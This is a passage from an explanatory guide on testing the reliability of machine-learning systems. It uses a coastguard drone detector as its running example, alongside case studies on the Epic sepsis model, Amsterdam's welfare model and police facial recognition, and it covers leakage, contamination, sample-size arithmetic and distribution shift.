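The Ministry of Defence wants teams that divide a single dataset to verify that each part has the same characteristics as the whole, which is harder when they split it by time. If the developers train on spring and summer flights and test on autumn ones, the two parts will differ in light, waves and clothing. A poor result could then be due to the season or to a weakness on people the model has not seen. With two years of flights, the developers can train on the first year and test on the second, so that both parts contain every season, but this leaves only half the data for training. They may want to retrain on both years after the test, but the coastguard would then be deploying an untested model.

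For an earlier estimate, developers can use k-fold cross-validation, which the Department of Defense guidebook describes as a common way to split development data. They divide the data into k parts and, for each part, train a model on the others and check it on that part. If each part is one of the four stations, the developers learn how much performance falls at a station that is new to the detector. Cross-validation can't replace verification, because the developers will use its results to choose a model.

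### Collecting and guarding the verification data

Even a careful split leaves both parts with the same camera faults and labelling mistakes. The Ministry of Defence therefore wants teams to collect verification data separately from training data where possible. It requires separate training, test and verification data, and recommends that teams draw them from sources relevant to the context of use and maintain each set independently. Teams should include the plan for curating the set-aside data in the original data requirements, so they need to budget for it before development begins. In the example, the coastguard has its own training department collect the data. The department recruits new volunteers, chooses which days to fly and does not tell the supplier what the volunteers wore.

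The ministry asks for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data match the intended behaviour within the operating conditions, which rules out pictures of swimmers in a pool. To check completeness, the verification team can look for empty cells in a grid of stations, seasons, wind strengths and clothing. The ministry also wants edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operating conditions. The team might fly in a wind of exactly force 6 and make a few flights after sunset. It should report the results from after sunset separately, because the 2% claim does not cover them. Accurate data come from sensors like those on the real system and have correct labels, which the volunteers' position trackers are meant to ensure.

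To balance their data, developers include extra rare cases so that the model learns to recognise them. A verification team includes them because it cannot measure performance on dark wetsuits from two or three examples, but it then has to correct the overall miss rate for the extra cases. In the earlier example, 5% of the people at sea wear dark wetsuits, and the detector misses 30% of them and 0.5% of everybody else. If half the people in the verification set wear dark wetsuits, the raw miss rate is 15.25%. A supplier could fairly object to that figure, because the miss rate weighted by the operational profile is just under 2%, which is inside the limit. The coastguard should still worry that the detector misses 30% of people in dark wetsuits.

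Some cases are too dangerous to stage, such as a child in rough water, and a supplier may offer computer-generated images instead. The ministry advises caution with such images, because a model can respond to features that a person would not notice. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests comparing real and generated data with principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. If the results differ greatly, the generated images are probably flawed. Similar results are weaker evidence that the images are sound, because the detector may respond to a small detail that the comparison missed.

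### Limiting how often anyone consults the data

Verification data lose some of their value each time the supplier learns a result. Under the coastguard's requirement, a detector that is not good enough has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. If the supplier submits five such detectors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This can happen without any cheating if the supplier keeps submitting detectors until one passes.

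The contract should therefore set the number of test attempts in advance. After a failure, the verification team can collect new images and give the old ones to the developers for training. It can also limit what it reveals about the failure. Developers who receive the missed images can fit the model to them, but a bare pass or fail gives them little idea what to repair. A workable compromise is to name the kind of difficulty, such as dark wetsuits in low sun, without releasing the images.

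Many public bodies will buy a finished product without access to the model inside it. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, government testers sometimes cannot query the model on its own. They then have to characterise the whole system, using tests aimed at known weaknesses of machine learning, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input and poor worst-case performance. The coastguard can do much of this without access to the model's parameters, by playing its own recorded flights through the product and counting the alarms at the operations desk.

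If the product runs on the supplier's servers, however, the supplier receives every test image. The coastguard should run the test on its own computers or forbid the supplier to keep the images. Sending unlabelled images and asking the supplier to return the detector's answers is less safe, because someone at the company could look at the pictures.

The Ministry of Defence requires as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds, and warns that its teams may need extra assurance staff or facilities to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence. It also advises teams to settle in the contract who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests. This matters to the coastguard because a supplier that owns the test images could train its next model on them.

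### Duplicates and leaked answers

Data can stop being unseen even if nobody opens the verification set early. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answer that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship will be missing in real use, so the test result usually overstates how well the model will perform.

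Duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose the developers have few images of dark wetsuits and copy each one ten times to give them more weight in training. If they make the copies before they split the data, some copies will fall into the training set and others into the test set, so the detector will be tested on images it trained on. A tester can find exact copies by comparing files, and near-copies, such as neighbouring video frames, by comparing compressed versions of the images. The tester then removes the matches and scores the detector again. Any fall in the score shows how much the duplicates had raised it.

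Answers can also leak into the inputs. Suppose the drone pilots flew lower during data collection whenever they spotted somebody, and the camera printed the height in a corner of each image. The detector could learn to rely on the printed height instead of the rest of the image. It would do well on any test made from such flights and fail in service, where it has to find people no pilot has spotted. An implausibly good score is one warning sign. A tester can check for this leak by covering the corner to see whether the detector's performance drops sharply, or by showing it only the corner to see whether it still does well.

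No software can decide in general which inputs are legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. A programmer might miss this problem, which a doctor would see at once. To judge its inputs, the coastguard likewise needs somebody who knows how the pilots fly.

To find out how common such errors are, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had examined the use of machine learning in their own fields. The 22 reviews they found covered 17 fields and identified errors in 294 papers, and every review reported leakage. The two researchers also keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

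These totals are lower bounds because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They cannot be used to estimate the share of all machine learning studies that have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not draw a representative sample and researchers are more likely to review a field they already suspect.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined four papers on civil war prediction from leading political science journals. All four had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so information about the test cases entered the training. Another used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

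According to the Princeton list, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so a public body that has only a supplier's test report could miss similar ones. It can ask for more detail, for example by using Princeton University's *REFORMS checklist template*, which has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. But a supplier that has not noticed a leak will answer the questions wrongly. The coastguard should therefore ask for the code and the list of files in each set, or test the system on its own images.

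### Repeated tuning and public test sets

Repeated tuning to the same test set is harder to detect than a duplicate, because no single step looks wrong. Image researchers had worried about it for years. Many chose their models by scores on the same test images for almost a decade, using two public collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of models.

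In 2019, Recht and colleagues extended the work to ImageNet, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar upload period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then ran published models on 10,000 of the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

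To explain the fall, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old test error, L_S, and the new one, L_S′, into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S − L_D is the effect of tuning models to the old test images. L_D − L_D′ is the effect of any difference between the populations the old and new images came from, and L_D′ − L_S′ is the random sampling error in the new test set. Sampling error could not explain the fall in accuracy, because with 10,000 images the 95% margin of error is at most one percentage point either way.

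Recht and colleagues could separate the effect of tuning from that of a change in the images only because they had many models from different years. If tuning had caused the drop in accuracy, the later models should have gained little on the new images, since researchers had had more time to fit them to the old images. Instead, each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely cause and that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

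Because the ranking was stable, a heavily used public test might well show the coastguard which of two suppliers has the better detector. But the coastguard's requirement is an absolute limit of 2%, and on ImageNet the absolute figures moved by more than ten points in a careful attempt to reproduce the same test. The finding about tuning may also not apply to a small test, because a test with 200 people is much easier to fit by accident than one with thousands of images. A sign of such fitting is a gap between results on the old test and on fresh images that widens with each new version of the detector.

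A public test set can also end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers of large models gather enormous quantities of text and pictures from the web, and these may include published test questions with their answers. Contamination can affect even a small supplier that has never looked at the test, because few suppliers train an image model from scratch. Most adapt a general model that another company trained on web pictures. If the coastguard had put last year's verification images online to help other rescue services, the general model might have been trained on them, and the supplier would have no way of knowing.

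One sign of contamination is a higher score on published cases than on unpublished ones of the same kind. Another is a jump in scores between models trained before the publication date and those trained after it. A tester can also give a language model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the question word for word. None of these signs is conclusive. As the ImageNet study showed, a fall of eleven points can come from slightly harder images, so the tester has to collect the published and unpublished cases in the same way and check that people find them equally difficult. Searching the training data for copies helps if the developer allows it, but a search for exact matches will miss a cropped picture or a translated question. It is easier to keep the verification images private until the coastguard has finished with them.

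### An outside validation: the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals' experience with a sepsis model shows the risk to buyers of relying on a developer's own test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

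In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 50%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

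Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset. Its developers counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. This difference should worry a buyer more than an arithmetic mistake would, because checking Epic's calculations would not have revealed it.

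Another problem was that the first model used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by relying on the doctor's judgment, much as the detector could rely on the pilot's descent. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first model's area under the curve in outside tests ranged from 0.83 down to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

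Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using data collected after it had gone live. This time the results supported the developer's figures. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

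The sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, between 74 and 87% of flagged patients, depending on the site, did not have sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every institution validate the model locally. They also warn that their results may overstate the model's performance, because the live alerts could have prompted doctors to order the tests and drugs that the study used to identify sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

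### Pilots on live cases

In a pilot, the system runs on live cases for a limited time before full deployment. Live cases are almost by definition unseen, and they arrive in their natural proportions. Kapoor and Narayanan report that limited deployment is among the most common recommendations for detecting leakage in engineering.

A pilot can reveal problems that remain after careful testing, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. The city worked on this model from 2021 to flag welfare applications that might need investigation. According to the City of Amsterdam, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data, and a member of staff checked the applications it flagged. The city also analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that tests revealed biased results, so the city revised the model and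 tried it on real applications. The pilot still showed biases, including against women, and the city scrapped the system.

In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation based on several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. They reported that the system had proved neither fair nor effective in the pilot. Historical data may have contributed to the gap between tests and live results. Records of past benefit investigations show whom staff chose to investigate and what they found, which is not the same as who was entitled to benefits. Correcting a bias on old applications also shows only that the correction works on those applications.

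A welfare office can stop a pilot and review the decisions, but the coastguard cannot undo a drowning. It should therefore run its pilot silently, with the lookouts still watching every picture and the detector's alarms going only to a log. At 2,000 images a day, a three-month pilot would give a very good estimate of the false alarm rate but much less information about misses. Only 12 or 13 people would come into view in that time, at a rate of 50 a year, and anyone missed by both the detector and the lookouts might never appear in the records. The coastguard therefore has to rely mainly on staged flights with volunteers to test whether the detector meets the limit on misses.

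## Working out how much testing a reliability claim needs

Staged flights are expensive because each one needs volunteers in cold water, a safety boat and a drone crew. The coastguard therefore wants to know how many it must pay for before it can say that the rebuilt detector misses at most 2% of people. A scene is one pass of a drone over one person in the water, and it ends in either an alarm or a miss. A short calculation gives the answer if the scenes are independent of one another and the different kinds of scene come in the same proportions as at sea.

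### A test without a miss

If a detector misses each person with probability p, it finds n people in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would find 100 people in a row 13% of the time, so finding all 100 is not enough. It would find 149 in a row only 4.9% of the time. If the coastguard tests on 149 people and passes only a detector that finds them all, a detector with a miss rate above 2% will pass less than one time in 20, which meets the requirement.

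For other limits, the coastguard needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−rt), and the same steps give t ≈ 3/r.

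| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 2% of people | 149 people |
| Misses at most 0.1% of people | 2,995 people |
| Fails at most once in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

A coastguard that wanted 99% confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the first figure from 149 to 228. The size of the population hardly matters. A fair sample of 149 people is enough whether 50 or 50,000 come into view each year.

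### Allowing for misses

A test that allows no misses will often reject good detectors. If the supplier's reported miss rate of 1% is correct, the detector would find 149 people in a row only 22% of the time. The coastguard would usually reject a product with half the miss rate it was willing to accept.

A larger test can allow some misses. The coastguard chooses the number allowed, k, so that a detector with a true miss rate of 2% has at most a 5% chance of missing k people or fewer. That chance is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k misses:

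Σ C(n, i) · 0.02ⁱ · 0.98ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n people the detector misses. With 1,000 scenes, the sum is 3.8% for k = 12 and 6.4% for k = 13. A detector with 12 misses therefore meets the requirement and one with 13 does not, even though 13 in 1,000 is only 1.3%. The second detector may well be good enough, but the test has not shown it with the confidence the coastguard asked for.

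| Scenes | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 236 | 1 | 4.9% | 32% |
| 456 | 4 | 4.9% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% |

The extra flights mostly benefit a supplier with a good product, since the risk of passing a bad one is about the same in every row. Asking the supplier to share the cost would be reasonable.

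The coastguard has to pick a row before the first flight. Suppose it plans to test on 149 people, sees one miss, and continues to 236 because one miss is acceptable there. Each rule is sound by itself, but using both gives a detector with a true miss rate of 2% two chances to pass, and a 7.5% chance of passing overall. Statisticians have designed tests that allow interim looks, but they set stricter limits at each one.

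### Scenes that resemble one another

All of this assumes that the 1,000 scenes are independent, as they would be if 1,000 volunteers each went into the water once. A coastguard is more likely to fly over 100 volunteers ten times each, and then scenes of the same person are not independent. If the detector misses a woman in a dark wetsuit on one pass, it will probably miss her on the next.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The number of scenes per volunteer is m, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two scenes of the same volunteer. This correlation is 0 if one result carries no information about the next and 1 if a volunteer's ten results are always the same. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,000 scenes give about as much information as 357 independent ones. A miss rate of 1.2%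 on 357 scenes is roughly four misses. Four misses are acceptable only with at least 456 scenes, so the detector that passed with 12 misses in 1,000 would now fail.

More passes over the same people add less and less information. As m grows, the value of the test approaches a limit of 100/ρ, or 500 independent scenes. With 280 volunteers and ten passes each, the test would be worth the full 1,000. Repeated flights on the same days also add less and less. If all the flights take place on three calm mornings, the coastguard learns little about how much the miss rate varies from day to day.

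The same problem affects false alarms on a larger scale, because empty images are easy to collect. If 10,000 independent empty images produced 400 false alarms, the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 95% confidence would be about 4.3%, below the coastguard's maximum of 5%. But 10,000 images from one afternoon may not be independent, since they may all show the same foam and the same six buoys.

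The groups matter only because the coastguard wants to generalize beyond the 1,000 scenes it tested. The count of misses on those scenes has no statistical uncertainty, since a frozen detector gives the same image the same score every time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, draws this distinction for tests of language models. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Evaluators often report a single percentage without making clear which they mean.

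NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, covers 22 language models on three common tests. Margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they account for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a buyer picked the higher-scoring model from such a pair, its lead might have been due to the choice of questions.

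Keller and colleagues recommend the generalized linear mixed model, which other sciences have long used. Roughly, it estimates the chance of a correct answer from the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. It often gives narrower margins of error than a simple average, but it needs more assumptions about the data. It also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. For the coastguard, volunteers would take the place of questions, and the split would show whether to use the next flight to test new volunteers or to make more passes over the same ones.

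On a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Lifeboat crews may be just as poor at predicting which swimmers a detector will miss. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy applies only to questions similar to those in the test, and an agency's staff may ask different ones.

### When the mix of cases changes

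The rebuilt detector works better in poor light than the old one, which found only 40 people in 100 after dusk. Suppose the coastguard is considering using it for an hour after sunset as well. The coastguard expects a tenth of people to come into view at dusk, so it films 900 of its 1,000 scenes in daylight and 100 at dusk, each with a different volunteer from other rescue services. The detector misses 5 people in daylight and 7 at dusk, a total of 12 in 1,000, so it passes.

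The two miss rates are very different, at 0.56% in daylight and 7% at dusk. In winter, the sun sets while people are still out on the water, and the share who come into view at dusk might rise to 30%. The estimated miss rate is then

0.70 × 0.56% + 0.30 × 7% ≈ 2.5%

which is over the limit. The estimate passes 2% once dusk accounts for more than about 22% of people. Nothing about the detector has changed, and a coastguard that kept only the total of 12 misses could not have seen this coming.

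The 2.5% is uncertain, with a rough upper limit of 3.8% at 95% confidence. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 dusk scenes. Another 900 daylight flights would barely reduce it, so the next flights should be at dusk. To support a separate claim of 2% for dusk, the coastguard would need at least 149 dusk scenes, even with no misses.

### Weighting a finer division of cases

Cases can also be divided by features other than light. Engineers who test conventional software have long weighted their results by the operational profile, which is the frequency of each kind of case in real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an established practice supported by industry standards, but still at an early stage for machine learning. The paper also distinguishes it from testing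 designed to find failures. A tester who deliberately looks for swimmers the detector will miss learns what to repair, but the share of misses in such a test does not estimate the miss rate at sea.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, took the idea much further. They worked at British universities and at Dstl, the defence laboratory, and wanted an upper bound on the chance that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. Their method has four steps:

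1. Divide the space of all possible inputs into small cells, so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often each cell will come up in use. This is its weight, Opᵢ.
3. Try many inputs in each cell and record the share that the model gets wrong, λᵢ.
4. Multiply each error rate by its weight and add them up: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

The third step makes the method attractive. An ordinary test checks the model once on each labelled image. Zhao and colleagues also apply the label to every nearby input, which gives them thousands of test cases from one labelled example and shows whether the model is steady around that example or just happened to be right at that point.

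Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs with different correct labels lie a minimum distance apart. It must be possible to work out that distance from the existing data, or some cells will contain inputs with different correct labels. The existing data must also reflect real use, although developers often collect extra rare cases on purpose. Within each cell, the method assumes that all inputs are equally likely. To calculate a margin of error, Zhao and colleagues also treat the estimates for different cells as independent, which they admit is hard to justify.

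The assumption that worries me least on paper and most in practice

 concerns empty cells, those without any labelled example. Zhao and colleagues label such a cell by a majority vote of the model's own predictions. If the model is consistently wrong there, the vote will be wrong too, and the errors will count as correct answers. They acknowledge that this fails in regions where the model does worse than random guessing, and suggest that people label those regions by hand, once somebody has found a way to detect them.

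Zhao and colleagues' main worked example has only two dimensions. The inputs are points in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. The model's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, but their method estimated 0.49%. They attribute the low figure to the model's robustness, though the voting in empty cells may also have contributed. Their printed upper bound, 0.4899%, is suspiciously close to the estimate. It follows from their formula only if the number in their variance column is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

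Images are far harder, because every pixel adds dimensions. A colour image with a million pixels has three million numbers, and splitting the range of each number in half would give 2 to the power of three million cells, a number with about 900,000 digits. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each small photograph to 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and examined only the 23,000 most frequently used. At 6.7 seconds per cell, that is about 43 hours of computing. They estimated an error of 23%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test, and gave no margin of error for their estimate.

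A figure like that is hard to use in a decision. The coastguard would do better with a coarse division that people can understand, such as four stations, three bands of wind, two of light and three kinds of clothing, which makes 72 cells. Proving the 2% limit separately in each cell would take 72 × 149 = 10,728 scenes without a miss, which would be too expensive, but the overall estimate needs only a fair number of scenes in the cells that are common or dangerous. Coarse cells can mask a weakness, for example if the detector misses only people in dark wetsuits who are floating face down.

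### Police facial recognition: error rates by group and threshold

Facial recognition software works much like the detector. It compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of faces, scores each comparison and returns the faces that score above a threshold. It can fail to return the right person, or return somebody else when the right person is not in the database. In the second case, the police may treat an innocent person as a suspect.

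NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a study by the National Physical Laboratory for the Home Office, measured both errors for the software that police used to search the Police National Database. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 faces. The right person was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False matches, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people |
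|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The software's error rate depends on the threshold and the demographic group, so no single row gives it. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate is 2.7%, but few people are in a group with a rate close to that. The figure for Black people combines 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches in this test, but the share of people correctly returned fell to 87% for Black people, compared with 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people.

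The error rate here also depends on the mix of cases. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches from each group, 34% of searches for people outside the database returned a false match. The figure fell to 15% when NPL reweighted the results to reflect the census, and to 13% with the mix of people whom police arrest. For Black women, it was 72% under all three mixes.

The published margins of error also show how much precision a test loses by using repeated pictures of the same people. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the standard error of the 2.7% would be about 0.26 percentage points, but NPL reports 0.5. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with a thousand independent searches.

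The Home Office has bought a replacement, which NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested on the same volunteers. It made no errors of either kind at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on this product's own scale, and NPL calls its accuracy at those settings perfect. If the 3,914 searches without a false match were independent, they would support a false match rate below 0.08% by the rule of three. Counting people instead of searches raises that limit to 0.74% for all 401 volunteers and 4.9% for the 60 Black women among them. Even these limits are generous, because NPL found the error-free range by looking at the results. A stricter test would fix the threshold before trying it on new people.

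Too few errors can also hide a difference between groups. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, all seven false alerts came from three of the 401 volunteers, two of them Black and one Asian. The difference between groups was not statistically significant, and NPL considers the software equitable at that setting under its criteria. The software produced 21 false alerts, from ten people, at a threshold of 50, and the difference was significant.

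Seven alerts were probably too few to reveal the bias at a threshold of 55, since it would be odd if it vanished between 50 and 55. NPL refers to police guidance that false alerts should stay below 1 in 1,000 passers-by (0.1%). With a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a threshold of 55, the estimated false alert rate for Black women is just under that, at 0.083%. But a rough upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.2%, so the test does not establish that the software meets the guidance for them.

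NPL's error rates may not hold for the pictures police use, and no threshold can fix that. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, reports that the police inspectorate found officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectorate also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could require tests with the kind of pictures police use.

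### Failure rates too low to test

The coastguard can test a limit of 2% in a few weeks. Civil aviation commonly uses a target of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would destroy an aircraft. By the rule of three, testing that target would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and testing would have to start again after any change to the software. Engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies listed probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021).

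Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish such rates for any software, and Littlewood and Strigini argued the same in a separate paper that year. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then only about one half. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore good grounds for trusting the system for the next ten hours, but far from enough for trusting it for the next billion.

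The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so the replies all bring in evidence from somewhere other than testing.

**Prior evidence.** Engineers usually have some idea of how reliable a system is before they test it. Suppose they give a controller a 90% chance of having no fault and a 10% chance of having a fault that causes one failure every 10,000 hours on average. After about 93,000 hours without a failure, or ten and a half years on one machine, the chance of failure in the next hour falls to the target of one in a billion. The test is feasible only because the engineers have ruled out rarer faults. If the fault might instead cause one failure every ten million hours, the same test would leave its probability at almost 10%, and the chance of failure in the next hour would be ten times the target. Zhao and colleagues note that suitable prior knowledge is hard to obtain for deep learning. The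 example also wouldn't apply to a detector, because nobody would give one a 90% chance of never missing anyone.

Thousands of computers can simulate billions of hours of operation, but only in situations their programmers thought of. If the programmers left out a situation that occurs once in ten million hours and always makes the system fail, the true failure rate is at least a hundred times the target of one failure per billion hours, however well the system did in simulation.

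**A simpler backup.** If two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. Testing each system separately would take 2,995 cases, instead of three million to test the pair. But cases that are difficult for one system tend to be difficult for the other. Suppose all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of cases, where each system fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent across all cases. Butler and Finelli objected that demonstrating independence takes about as much testing as it was supposed to save. A backup is more convincing if it works on a different principle and is simple enough to check completely, such as the written rule that sends the drone home at 25%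 charge.

**Formal proof.** A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so it needs no sample. For example, it can establish that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a given size, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

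The coastguard could use similar proofs for the software around the model, to establish that no damaged image file can crash the server and that the program always sends an alarm to the operations desk when a score passes the threshold. These guarantees are worthwhile because a crash counts as a miss. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and nobody can specify in pixels what a person in the water looks like. Researchers can prove narrower facts about a model, such as that no tiny change to one particular image will alter its label. According to Zhao and colleagues, the regions such proofs cover are usually even smaller than their cells. The coastguard still needs the test flights to find out whether a swimmer in a dark wetsuit scores above the threshold.

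## Testing under changed conditions

The sample sizes in the last section apply only if next winter's patrols resemble the test flights, and some patrols will not. The coastguard may buy a new camera, or a week of haze may set in, and repeating the same test flights would not show how the detector performs in either case. Testers have to change the conditions on purpose to learn which changes the detector can handle.

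A case can be new in several ways, and each needs a different test:

- **More of the same.** A new volunteer in ordinary clothes swims on a clear day, in front of the usual camera. The verification flights cover such cases, and the sample sizes apply directly.
- **Familiar cases under altered conditions.** The same sort of swimmer appears in thicker haze or rougher water than most of the training images show, but still within the listed operating conditions. The detector has to meet its requirement here too, although a test with the usual mix of weather will contain few such cases.
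- **Cases outside the operating conditions.** A search runs on into thick fog. Nobody has promised that the detector will find anyone, so the tester checks whether the system gives a warning and a lookout takes over.

Testers can check the handover only for conditions they think of, and the Ministry of Defence considers it unlikely that a team can identify every possible input outside the intended design.

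### Types of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Let x be an image and y the right answer, "person" or "no person". The probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular answer has two factorisations:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the chance that an image like x shows a person, and p(x | y) describes what images with or without a person look like. Researchers classify a shift by which factor changes.

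**Changed inputs**, or covariate shift, means that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Winter brings more images of breaking waves, but a head among the waves is still a person. The coastguard can reweight its test results to the new mix, as it did for dusk, but only if the test included enough of these images.

**Changed frequency of outcomes**, or label shift, means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, twice as many people may go swimming in a heatwave. The miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same, but the number of false alarms for each correct alarm roughly halves.

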